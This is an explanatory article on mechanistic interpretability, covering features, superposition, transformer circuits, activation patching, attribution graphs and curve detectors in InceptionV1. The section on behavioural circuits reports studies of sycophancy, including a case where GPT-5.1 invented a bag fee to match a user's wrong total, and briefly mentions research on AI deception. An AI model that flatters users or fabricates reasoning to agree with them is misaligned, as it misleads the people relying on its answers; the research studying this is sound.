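# Feature circuits, algorithmic circuits and behavioural circuits in neural networks

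## What a circuit is and how one is found

A neural network is a computer program made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, which in many networks turns negative totals into zero. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are right. The engineers who build a network therefore know how it was trained but don't know in detail what it learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to find this out by studying the internal computations of the finished network.

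A circuit is a group of units in a neural network, together with the connections between them, that does an identifiable job. Some circuits detect a property of the input, such as a curve in a photograph. Others carry out an operation, such as copying a name from earlier in a text. Researchers have also traced circuits behind broad chatbot behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests. They began studying circuits in image classifiers around 2020 and in language models soon afterwards.

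### Features, directions and circuits

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about one image classifier, InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues drew on thousands of hours of work on individual neurons to make three claims about neural networks in general. They called the claims speculative and modelled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839, two of which are still accepted in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong.

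The first claim is that features are the basic units of a network and that they correspond to directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a floppy ear. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, which the researcher treats as a single variable. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations (their output values) on an image are 3 and 1, and the direction for "floppy ear" gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The strength of the feature is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In InceptionV1, single neurons often worked well enough as feature directions.

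Later usage is somewhat stricter. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature both to predict the presence of its concept and to affect the model's behaviour when a researcher strengthens or suppresses it. Correlation with floppy ears alone would not be enough. They also treat the link between features and straight directions as a useful approximation, since some properties seem to need curved or multi-dimensional structures.

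The second claim is that weights join features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features themselves. For example, one neuron in the middle layers of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its incoming weights show that window features excite it from the top of its field of view and wheel features from the bottom. The earlier of two connected features excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and suppresses it if the weight is negative. Olah and colleagues stressed that an account of a circuit is falsifiable, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Many of their circuits had fewer than a dozen features, but the definition sets no size limit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit more generally as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components or features, and its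 edges are the routes by which the output of one node becomes input to another.

The remaining claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal: they had seen a couple of low-level visual features, including curve detectors, recur in several image classifiers. Later evidence supports a weak version of the claim better than a strong one. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the view that separately trained models arrive at similar computational patterns, but much less for the view that their internal representations converge on one form. This matters in practice because researchers can't apply what they learn from a circuit to other models if it exists in only one.

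Single neurons often turned out to be a poor guide. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images that researchers generate to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not some subtle quality that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and such neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

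Olah and colleagues found one place where the mixing happens, the layer after the car detector. That layer has no car neuron of its own, and the weights there spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. This is possible because a space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give every feature its own.

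### The parts of a transformer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, a type of network whose parts differ from those of an image classifier. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the rest of the computation in a form that much later work on circuits uses. At each position in the text there is a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer cannot overwrite the stream, although it can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the token's first vector and everything that the layers have added since. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

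$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \text{MLP}_\ell(h')$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, $\text{Attn}_\ell$ is what the attention heads add and $\text{MLP}_\ell$ is what the MLP layer adds. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

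Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each term contributed to a given logit. Two components twenty layers apart can still form an edge, since what the earlier one added remains in the stream for the later one to use. One drawback is that no operation in the stream singles out its individual coordinates, so features may lie along any direction. Another is that the stream is crowded. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

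The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to produce inputs for a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies the non-linear function to each input and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. Barez and colleagues say these layers usually transform features and retrieve facts.

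Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. Elhage and colleagues showed that the arithmetic of a head separates into two parts. The QK part (query and key) determines which positions the head attends to. It computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position up to that point, multiplies the query by each key, and converts the results into shares of attention that add up to one. The resulting attention pattern is $A = \text{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x)$, where $x$ is the stream at all positions and softmax is the conversion into shares. The OV part (output and value) determines what information the head moves, by applying the fixed matrix product $W_O W_V$ to the stream at the positions that receive attention. For example, at the word "she"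 in a story about Mary, the QK part of a head might put most of the attention on "Mary", and the OV part might carry over the identity of the name. The head would draw from another word if its QK weights were different, and changing its OV weights instead would make it carry over something else about "Mary", perhaps that it began a sentence.

### Activation patching

Language models have a very large number of possible connections. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) reports 260,956 candidate edges in a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, counting only the part that leads up to layer 15 and treating whole attention and MLP outputs, not single neurons, as nodes. Olah and colleagues could read the weights around their car detector one by one, but nobody can do that for so many edges, so researchers intervene in the computation and observe the output.

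The basic intervention is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from a different input to measure the component's causal effect. For example, it can test whether a certain attention head helps a model recall that Paris is the capital of France. The test takes three runs, illustrated here with invented scores.

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The capital of France is". The researcher stores the activation of every component and records a score *m*, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. With Paris minus Rome as the score, say that *m* comes to 6.
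2. In the corrupted run, the model receives "The capital of Italy is". The researcher again stores the activations and computes the same score, still Paris minus Rome, which is now −4.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the clean prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation of the one head with its value from the corrupted run and lets everything after it run as normal. If the score comes to 3, the head has an effect of 6 − 3 = 3 on this prompt.

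*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes the standard requirement that the corrupted prompt keep the structure of the clean one and change only the information the task depends on. "The capital of Italy is" has the same grammar and type of answer as the clean prompt, so a difference between the runs can be attributed to the change of country. A prompt about football would also change many other things, and the patch would mix their effects.

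A researcher can also patch in the other direction, starting from the corrupted prompt, restoring a component's clean activation and measuring how much of the right answer returns. Patching the clean run shows which components the model depends on, while restoring shows which are enough to bring the answer back. The results can disagree when several components do the same work. Where no natural counterpart exists, researchers use ablation, removing a component's contribution or replacing it with an uninformative value such as zero or an average. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), for example, replaces each neuron's activation with its mean over a large set of sums separate from the test problems. Path patching is a finer variant of patching that changes only what one component passes to another, and so tests a single edge.

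### From single patches to a whole circuit

Several algorithms automate the search. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, patching each edge in turn and deleting it if the score changes by less than a set threshold. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) ranks the edges instead. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by an estimate of how sensitive the score is to that edge. It averages this sensitivity estimate over points on a straight line between the two runs.

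Rankings have become popular because they take less compute. ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests, while plain EAP, the method that EAP-IG refines, scores every edge from two forward runs and one backward pass to compute the sensitivities. But EAP's scores only approximate the effects of real patches, and a ranking doesn't determine how many edges to include in the circuit. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models do arithmetic, chose the number by starting with the 100 highest-ranked edges and adding 20 at a time until the circuit recovered between 99 and 101 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

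"Recovered" needs a definition, and most definitions rest on patching at the scale of the whole circuit. In a circuit-only run, the edges inside the circuit carry their clean activations and all other edges carry corrupted ones. A circuit-ablated run does the reverse. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use the two runs to define faithfulness, *F*, and necessity, *N*:

$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

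$$N = \frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{circuit ablated})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

Faithfulness and necessity are both fractions of the gap between the clean score and the corrupted score. Faithfulness is the fraction the circuit recovers when only the circuit is left intact, and necessity is the fraction that disappears when only the circuit is knocked out.

In the invented example, the gap was 6 − (−4) = 10. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit of 50 edges and the circuit-only run scores 4.5. Then *F* = (4.5 − (−4)) / 10 = 0.85. If the circuit-ablated run scores −3, then *N* = (6 − (−3)) / 10 = 0.9. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu follow a convention under which a circuit is faithful if *F* is at least 0.85, so this circuit would just qualify.

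A circuit with a high *F* may be enough to produce the right answer without being needed for it. Suppose the model has a second route to "Paris" outside the 50 edges. The circuit-only run would still score 4.5, but the second route might keep the score at 4 when the circuit is ablated, so *N* would be (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. *F* can also exceed 1 when the edges outside the circuit normally lower the right answer's score, because corrupting them raises it.

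Larger circuits have an advantage on *F*, since a circuit containing every edge would score exactly 1. One safeguard is to compare a circuit with random sets of edges of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) did this for 75 circuits, using 100 random sets for each, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets. Scores are harder to compare across studies. That paper uses "faithfulness" for the distance between the output probabilities of the circuit and the full model, so a lower number is better. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the score for even a single well-known circuit changes with details such as whether the researcher ablates nodes or edges.

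### Learned features and attribution graphs

Patching can establish that an MLP layer matters for an answer without revealing what the layer represents, and superposition makes its neurons an unreliable place to look. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the underlying features. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite the activations at one place in a model as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of which are zero. Its decoder assigns a direction to each entry of *z* and adds up the directions of the active entries to give a reconstruction, $\hat{h}$. Training minimises

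$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total activity in *z*, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then name each feature after the texts on which it is most active. Barez and colleagues report that two dictionaries trained from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

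A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder helps explain the computation in an MLP layer. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input using a few active features, so it can replace the layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version. Each feature takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This keeps circuits short because the same information does not need a new feature at every layer.

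Replacing all the MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders produces a replacement model, which only roughly copies the original. The best one that Ameisen and colleagues made for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add error nodes, which correct the difference at each layer, and fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt. Fixing the attention patterns and rescaling factors also lets them calculate the direct effect of one feature on another by simple multiplication.

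An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects: it shows which features caused which others, and the output, on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. The strength of an edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the linear paths between them. To take invented numbers again, a source with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to its target. The sum of all incoming edges is the target's input, and the target becomes active if this exceeds a threshold.

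The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the amount of behaviour the graph explains by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes remain, so researchers group features with related meanings by hand. Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it shows what the OV parts of the heads carried from one position to another, but not why the QK parts selected those positions.

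*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model could have done the same, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from a similar sentence in its training data.

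The graph contains both. Features for Dallas excite features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" excite a group that raises the probability of capital cities in general, and this group and the Texas features together excite features that promote "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses Texas also contributes. These findings describe the replacement model and are only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on the original model. They fixed their labels and groupings before the tests. When they suppressed the Dallas features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values, the Texas features weakened, the general capital-city features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-city group, the model produced completions that were not capitals.

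Swapping features gave the most direct evidence for the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that answer. The same method worked with places that are not American states, although some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into the circuit.

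Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a result this clear is not typical. An attribution graph is also narrower in scope than the circuits that ACDC and EAP-IG usually produce. Those methods average their scores over a set of prompts that share a task and return one circuit meant to work for all of them. The Dallas graph covers one sentence, and only further graphs or interventions can show whether the model finds the capital of Ohio in the same way.

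## Three kinds of circuit, told apart by what they do

The evidence needed to support a claim about a circuit depends on what the circuit is supposed to do. Whether the Dallas circuit would also work for Ohio matters a great deal if the claim is that the model has a general procedure for finding capitals, but much less if the claim is only that certain features become active when a text is about Texas. The functions that researchers have traced so far fall roughly into three kinds.

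- A feature circuit computes whether, or how strongly, some property is present in the input. Researchers have explained it when they can say which inputs switch its output on and how the weights bring that about.
- An algorithmic circuit applies the same operation, such as copying or comparing, to varying content. Researchers have explained it when they can state an operation that correctly predicts what the circuit will do with content they have not yet tried.
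- A behavioural circuit drives a disposition that is visible across many prompts and over whole responses, such as refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have explained it when they can say what makes the disposition appear on some prompts and not on others.

This is a working division with no agreed source. It combines distinctions that researchers usually draw separately, and its boundaries are loose because circuits themselves are. When a participant in the forum discussion *What is a circuit?* asks how crisp circuits are, the answer is "Generally, not crisp." Some well-studied circuits fit more than one kind. The division is useful mainly because evidence that would settle a claim about one kind of circuit can be almost irrelevant to a claim about another.

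### The evidence each kind needs

Researchers studying a feature circuit start with its inputs. Photographs alone are a poor test of a curve detector, because a curve in a photograph is usually the edge of an object, such as a wheel or a cup, and the detector might be responding to the object. Researchers therefore draw synthetic stimuli, simple images in which they control each property. They vary one property and plot the response to get a tuning curve. Olah and colleagues took these methods from visual neuroscience and applied them to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Each detector responded to drawn curves near one orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.

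Such tests can't rule out that the detector also responds to a stimulus nobody thought to draw. The weights help because they show what can excite the detector. Olah and colleagues worked out from the weights how it detects curves and saw no sign that anything else excites it, though there were many small weights they could not explain. They then built a copy with weights set by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

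A tuning curve is little help in describing a circuit that copies, because such a circuit has no preferred input. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it predicts "ley". The circuit should perform the same operation on arbitrary tokens, so a researcher can test it on invented names or random strings, which the model cannot have memorised.

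Changes of wording can also alter the circuit. *The Validation Gap* therefore used eight templates for short arithmetic problems containing a mistake, and varied the names and numbers within each. It traced a separate circuit for each template and looked for edges that recurred. An edge that appears for only one template probably has more to do with the wording than with checking sums. When the mistake was in the sum itself, as in "5 + 8 = 16", the 245 edges present in at least five of the eight circuits were enough to recover approximately the full performance of one small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B. When the sum was right but the final answer misquoted it, the 53 edges common to all eight circuits were enough. All the sums added single-digit numbers to reach a two-digit total, so showing that this circuit checks sums in general would require tests on larger numbers.

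Dispositions are harder to score, because a model can agree with a user in many ways and may take several sentences to do it. Researchers usually let the model write freely and have a judge, often another language model, classify each reply. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) did this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily or to flatter them. Its test problems asked for greatest common divisors, and the user offered no answer, a right answer or a wrong one. When the user's answer was wrong, GPT-4o received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and labelled the reply "AGREED" or "CORRECTED".

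Those two verdicts don't cover replies that give a third number, wrong but different from the user's. Such replies do occur. The preprint *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 adopted a wrong hint on 24 to 32 per cent of the problems in an easier set and on none in a harder set. On one of the hard problems, it made its own mistake instead. The preprint calls this incapacity, and counting it as resistance to the user would be misleading.

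The opposite error is to count ignorance as sycophancy, since a model that can't add may accept a wrong sum because it can't tell that the sum is wrong. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) guarded against this by multiplying each true total by a random factor between 100,000 and a million, which made the sums absurd. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) kept the sums plausible and used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view.

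A judge can also be used to find out when a disposition gets stronger. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested models on the same questions with and without a false belief stated by the user, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." With the false belief, the error rate of models trained to sound warm was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed emotion. But the warm models' error rate was already 6.8 points higher on the plain questions, so extra agreement with the user can explain only part of the difference.

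Results like these describe a disposition as it appears in the model's replies. To show that a circuit causes it, a researcher also has to intervene on the circuit and have the judge score the replies again, over a similar range of prompts. An effect on the next token of one prompt would not be enough.

### One exchange under all three tests

Suppose a user asks for 5 + 8 and the model answers 13. The user replies that a calculator gave 16. The model apologises and agrees that 5 + 8 is 16.

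A feature circuit may have detected that the user was contradicting the model. To test this, a researcher would write messages that contradict the model in many ways, along with near misses, such as messages in which the user reports someone else's objection without sharing it. The researcher would record which messages activate the feature, then trace the earlier features and weights that activate it.

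The model may also still represent the correct sum. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. On three-digit additions, the probes could recover both the model's answer and the correct one, even when the two differed. The errors were the model's own arithmetic mistakes, so the result may not apply to errors made under pressure from a user. A probe also can't settle the second half of the test for a feature circuit, because it doesn't show how the weights produced the number.

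An algorithmic circuit may have compared 16 with the right total. To test this, the researcher would change the numbers and the setting, from bare sums to apples or coins, and see whether the same edges still separate right totals from wrong ones. The circuits in *The Validation Gap* do this kind of check in the middle layers, while most of the addition takes place in higher layers. A model with this arrangement might accept 16 because its check is poor, and its reply would look exactly like sycophancy even if the model had no tendency to please the user.

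The behavioural test can help separate these explanations. If the check is at fault, the model should accept "5 + 8 = 16" about as often in a textbook exercise as from an insistent user, and it should disagree when the same user is wrong about the capital of Australia. If the cause is a disposition to agree, the model should accept the user's errors on other subjects too, and it should accept errors less often when nobody has stated an opinion.

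The researcher would also have to read each reply to the end, because scoring it straight after the arithmetic could miss a wrong final answer. In one case from *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, GPT-5.1 correctly calculated the cost of eight apples at $2 each, then invented a shopping bag fee to reach the user's figure of $19.

All three kinds of circuit could contribute to the apology. Detecting the contradiction might strengthen a disposition to agree, which might then outweigh the result of the comparison. This is only a sketch, since the evidence for its parts comes from different models and tasks. There may also be more than one disposition to agree. Vennemeyer and colleagues added a direction to the residual stream that made models agree with false claims more often but had little effect on how often they agreed with true ones. Seeing this difference requires recording whether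 each claim was true as well as whether the model agreed.

### Other ways of sorting circuits

Researchers more often classify circuits by what their nodes are. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options and their trade-offs. Whole layers are few enough to test one at a time but hard to interpret. Researchers can still test every neuron and attention head, but many of these are polysemantic, and ablating one head sometimes causes others to compensate. Learned directions are often the easiest to interpret, but there are infinitely many of them, so nobody can test them all.

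This classification is the useful one for choosing a method, but it is not enough to establish what a circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model that refused a request did so because it represented the request as toxic or because the text mentioned a demographic group. Either feature could be a direction in the same layer, but a model that relied on the mention of the group would be much less likely to refuse the right requests in new situations.

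The two classifications use the name "feature circuit" for different things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use it as short for their own term, which describes circuits whose nodes are features learned by sparse autoencoders, together with error terms. One of their circuits chooses "does" after "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" and not "managers". Marks and colleagues describe this circuit as an interpretable algorithm. Judged by what it does, it is largely an algorithmic circuit, although the part that detects a singular subject is a feature circuit in this report's sense. A circuit whose nodes are ordinary neurons, like the curve detectors, can also be a feature circuit in this sense. The word "feature" is ambiguous too. A participant in *What is a circuit?* explains that some researchers now use "feature"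 only for the property of the input and call the model's internal representation of that property a "latent".

Another approach is to look for motifs, abstract patterns that recur in many circuits. Olah and colleagues borrowed the term from systems biology for patterns they kept seeing in vision models, such as detecting two cases separately and then combining them. Understanding a motif makes it easier to understand every circuit that contains it, and they thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits. However, a motif doesn't determine what a circuit does, since the same pattern could combine two views of a dog's head or two grounds for refusing a request.

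The best-known scheme comes from David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who in 1982 proposed three levels for analysing any system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents prices as decimal digits, adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a total is too large for one digit. At the implementation level, it does this with mechanical parts or silicon chips.

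Marr's levels are three descriptions of one system, so any circuit can be described at all three, and the levels don't correspond to the three kinds of circuit. He and colleagues illustrate this with grammar. A researcher might claim that a model completes sentences grammatically, that it finds the subject and then its number before choosing the verb, or that a certain set of neurons encodes the number. Identifying those neurons would not by itself establish the order of the steps. Marr's levels are useful for catching such gaps between a claim and its evidence.

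For deception, He and colleagues list questions at each level of analysis, from how to define lying for an AI system to which attention heads support it. They find that most research has addressed implementation, while the computational level remains relatively unexplored. This is a problem for behavioural circuits because a judge can't score a disposition that nobody has defined, so the definition has to come before the search for heads.

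Researchers disagree about where circuits belong in Marr's scheme. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places them at the implementation level and gives induction heads, a type of attention head, as its example. Davies and Khakzar place the study of circuits at the algorithmic level. Both choices are reasonable, since a list of a circuit's heads describes its implementation and the rule those heads follow is an algorithm.

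Davies and Khakzar also come closest to the three-way division. They separate semantic interpretation, the study of what properties a model represents, from algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on them. These resemble feature circuits and algorithmic circuits, but Davies and Khakzar have no separate category for dispositions because they treat behaviour as what both kinds of interpretation help to explain. Their semantic category is also wider than feature circuits because it includes probes, which can find a property in a model's activations without identifying any of the connections that compute it.

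## Circuits that detect features in images

The usual example of an explained feature circuit is the one that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network trained only to sort photographs into categories. During training, one of its early layers, mixed3b, developed ten neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and together the ten cover most orientations.

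### How early curve detectors build later ones

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a map of activations. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, here five by five. Each weight gives the effect of the earlier neuron's activation at one position relative to the later neuron.

The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues examined the grid of weights connecting one of these to a mixed3b detector with the same orientation. The weights are strongly positive along an arc that matches the curve, and zero or slightly negative around it. The later detector therefore responds most when the earlier one detects a piece of similar curve at each point along the arc. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc,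 so they inhibit the later one. For example, arch-shaped pieces along the line excite an arch detector and cup-shaped pieces inhibit it, so a wavy line, which contains both, should excite it less than a true arch.

The weights also rotate with the curve, so a detector for a curve at 90 degrees to the first has much the same arc of positive weights, turned by 90 degrees. Olah and colleagues call this pattern equivariance, a motif they saw repeatedly. It makes the circuit far easier to describe, because one rule covers all ten neurons.

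Rabiza (2024) recounts in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that the researchers traced the circuit back to the image through the first five convolutional layers. Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a single orientation, feed rudimentary line detectors. Those feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the detectors in mixed3b.

### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

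Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves, rather than clocks, a texture, or a mix of curves and something else. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues reported many of the experiments in *Curve Detectors* (2020).

1. An algorithm adjusts the pixels of an image until it excites the neuron as strongly as possible. The results show curves, even when the algorithm also rewards variety. Everything in these images is there because it raised the activation, so the neuron can't merely be responding to something that accompanies curves in photographs.
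2. Photographs that strongly excite the neuron contain curves at the expected orientation. This rules out the possibility that the artificial images are freaks, unlike anything that normally activates the neuron.
3. Simple drawings of curves can raise the activation to 24 standard deviations above average, and colour and brightness make little difference. The neuron therefore doesn't need the objects or lighting that come with curves in photographs. Drawn angles excite it less than curves, and more as researchers round them off, so it isn't responding to just any shape at the right orientation.
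4. When researchers rotate a photograph that excites one neuron, its activation gradually falls and that of the neuron for the next orientation rises. The ten neurons must be detecting rotated versions of one feature, and not ten different things that happen to involve curves.
5. The weights show no obvious second cause of activation, which counts against a trigger that the test images happened to miss.
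6. Later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. This counts against the idea that "curve" is only the researchers' label and that the network uses the activations for something else.
7. The copy that the researchers built with hand-set weights behaves much like the original. An account of the circuit that sounded right but lacked an essential step would fail this test.

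*Curve Circuits* (2021) tested the hand-built network's artificial neurons and those in the trained network on the same drawn curves, and their activations were approximately the same across a range of radii and orientations. Rabiza calls the resemblance close, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) says the copy reproduces the main findings from the trained network. This is strong evidence that the method read from the weights can detect curves. However, drawn curves are the easiest case because they have none of the clutter of photographs, and the match doesn't show that the weights left out of the explanation have no effect.

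The evidence from photographs is less clear. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand for one of the ten neurons without seeing its activations. The images that activated it strongly reliably showed curves. But the neuron is active in 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly, and he could see no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly. To judge how much the weak activations matter, Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. On this measure, clear and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's output.

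They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. When they traced activations back to the previous layer and generated images of what had activated the neuron, the images showed faint curves that they had missed when labelling. After hundreds of images, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves and could no longer trust what he saw. The explanation is plausible but partly circular, because the generated images come from the network's own earlier curve detectors.

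The family of curve detectors extends beyond these ten neurons, which leave gaps at some orientations. Neurons that respond to two orientations at once help fill the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same part of the network and found more curve features in the gaps, so a list of neurons was incomplete even for the best-studied feature. The paper is an early report that gives examples rather than a systematic comparison. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) studied how the joint response of the family changes as a curve turns through 360 degrees. The response contained waves that repeat two and three times per turn, in addition to the single wave per turn that would describe a plain circle. Control tests ruled out noise and the autoencoder as the source of these extra waves.

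### Blurred backgrounds, dog heads and cars

Researchers might have expected to find curve detectors, but high-low frequency detectors, also in the early layers, initially confused Olah and colleagues. Each responds to fine detail on one side of its field of view and smooth variation on the other. A photograph of a dog in front of a blurred lawn has this contrast along the dog's outline, so the detectors help find the edges of objects. Like curve detectors, they come in families with different orientations, and all seven arguments apply to them with small changes, such as drawing textures instead of curves. The arguments therefore don't depend on guessing in advance what a neuron detects.

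The circuit for dog heads spans four layers. Over three layers, one group of neurons responds to heads that face left and a mirrored group responds to heads that face right. The two groups inhibit each other at each step. Later neurons take input from both groups and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this motif "unioning over cases". They were surprised that training had produced it, because the network could have learned to detect eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement instead.

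The spatial arrangement of the weights fits this account. Some neurons detect a head joined to a neck, and the head excites them only if it is on the correct side. Where the two groups merge, the excitatory weights extend from the centre in different directions, so that snouts from either side meet at the same point. However, parts of a head also influence the later detectors more directly, bypassing both groups. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account by editing the weights, but *Zoom In* reports no such test. The evidence is weaker than for curves, where the hand-built network tests the whole account.

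The car feature becomes hard to trace after the car detector, because the next layer mixes it into dog neurons. The detector responds only to cars, so the network must have separated the feature before mixing it. If the network had computed the car and dog features together, the mixing might have been unavoidable. Olah and colleagues suggest that mixing the features saves neurons for more important tasks. A researcher who follows the car feature forwards soon has no single neuron left to test.

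*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) separated the unrelated features that a single neuron responds to by examining the neuron's inputs. One such neuron responded to both terriers and metal cylinders. An algorithm removed all connections except those needed to preserve the response to terriers, then did the same for cylinders, and the two resulting circuits were distinct. As a control, the same procedure on two random halves of the images produced circuits that largely overlapped, so the separation must have come from what the images showed.

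### The same detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, as well as InceptionV1. They also found such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal and said that proper evidence would require showing that many models form the same features, with the same pattern of weights between them. Correlated features would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies might be active on nearly the same photographs.

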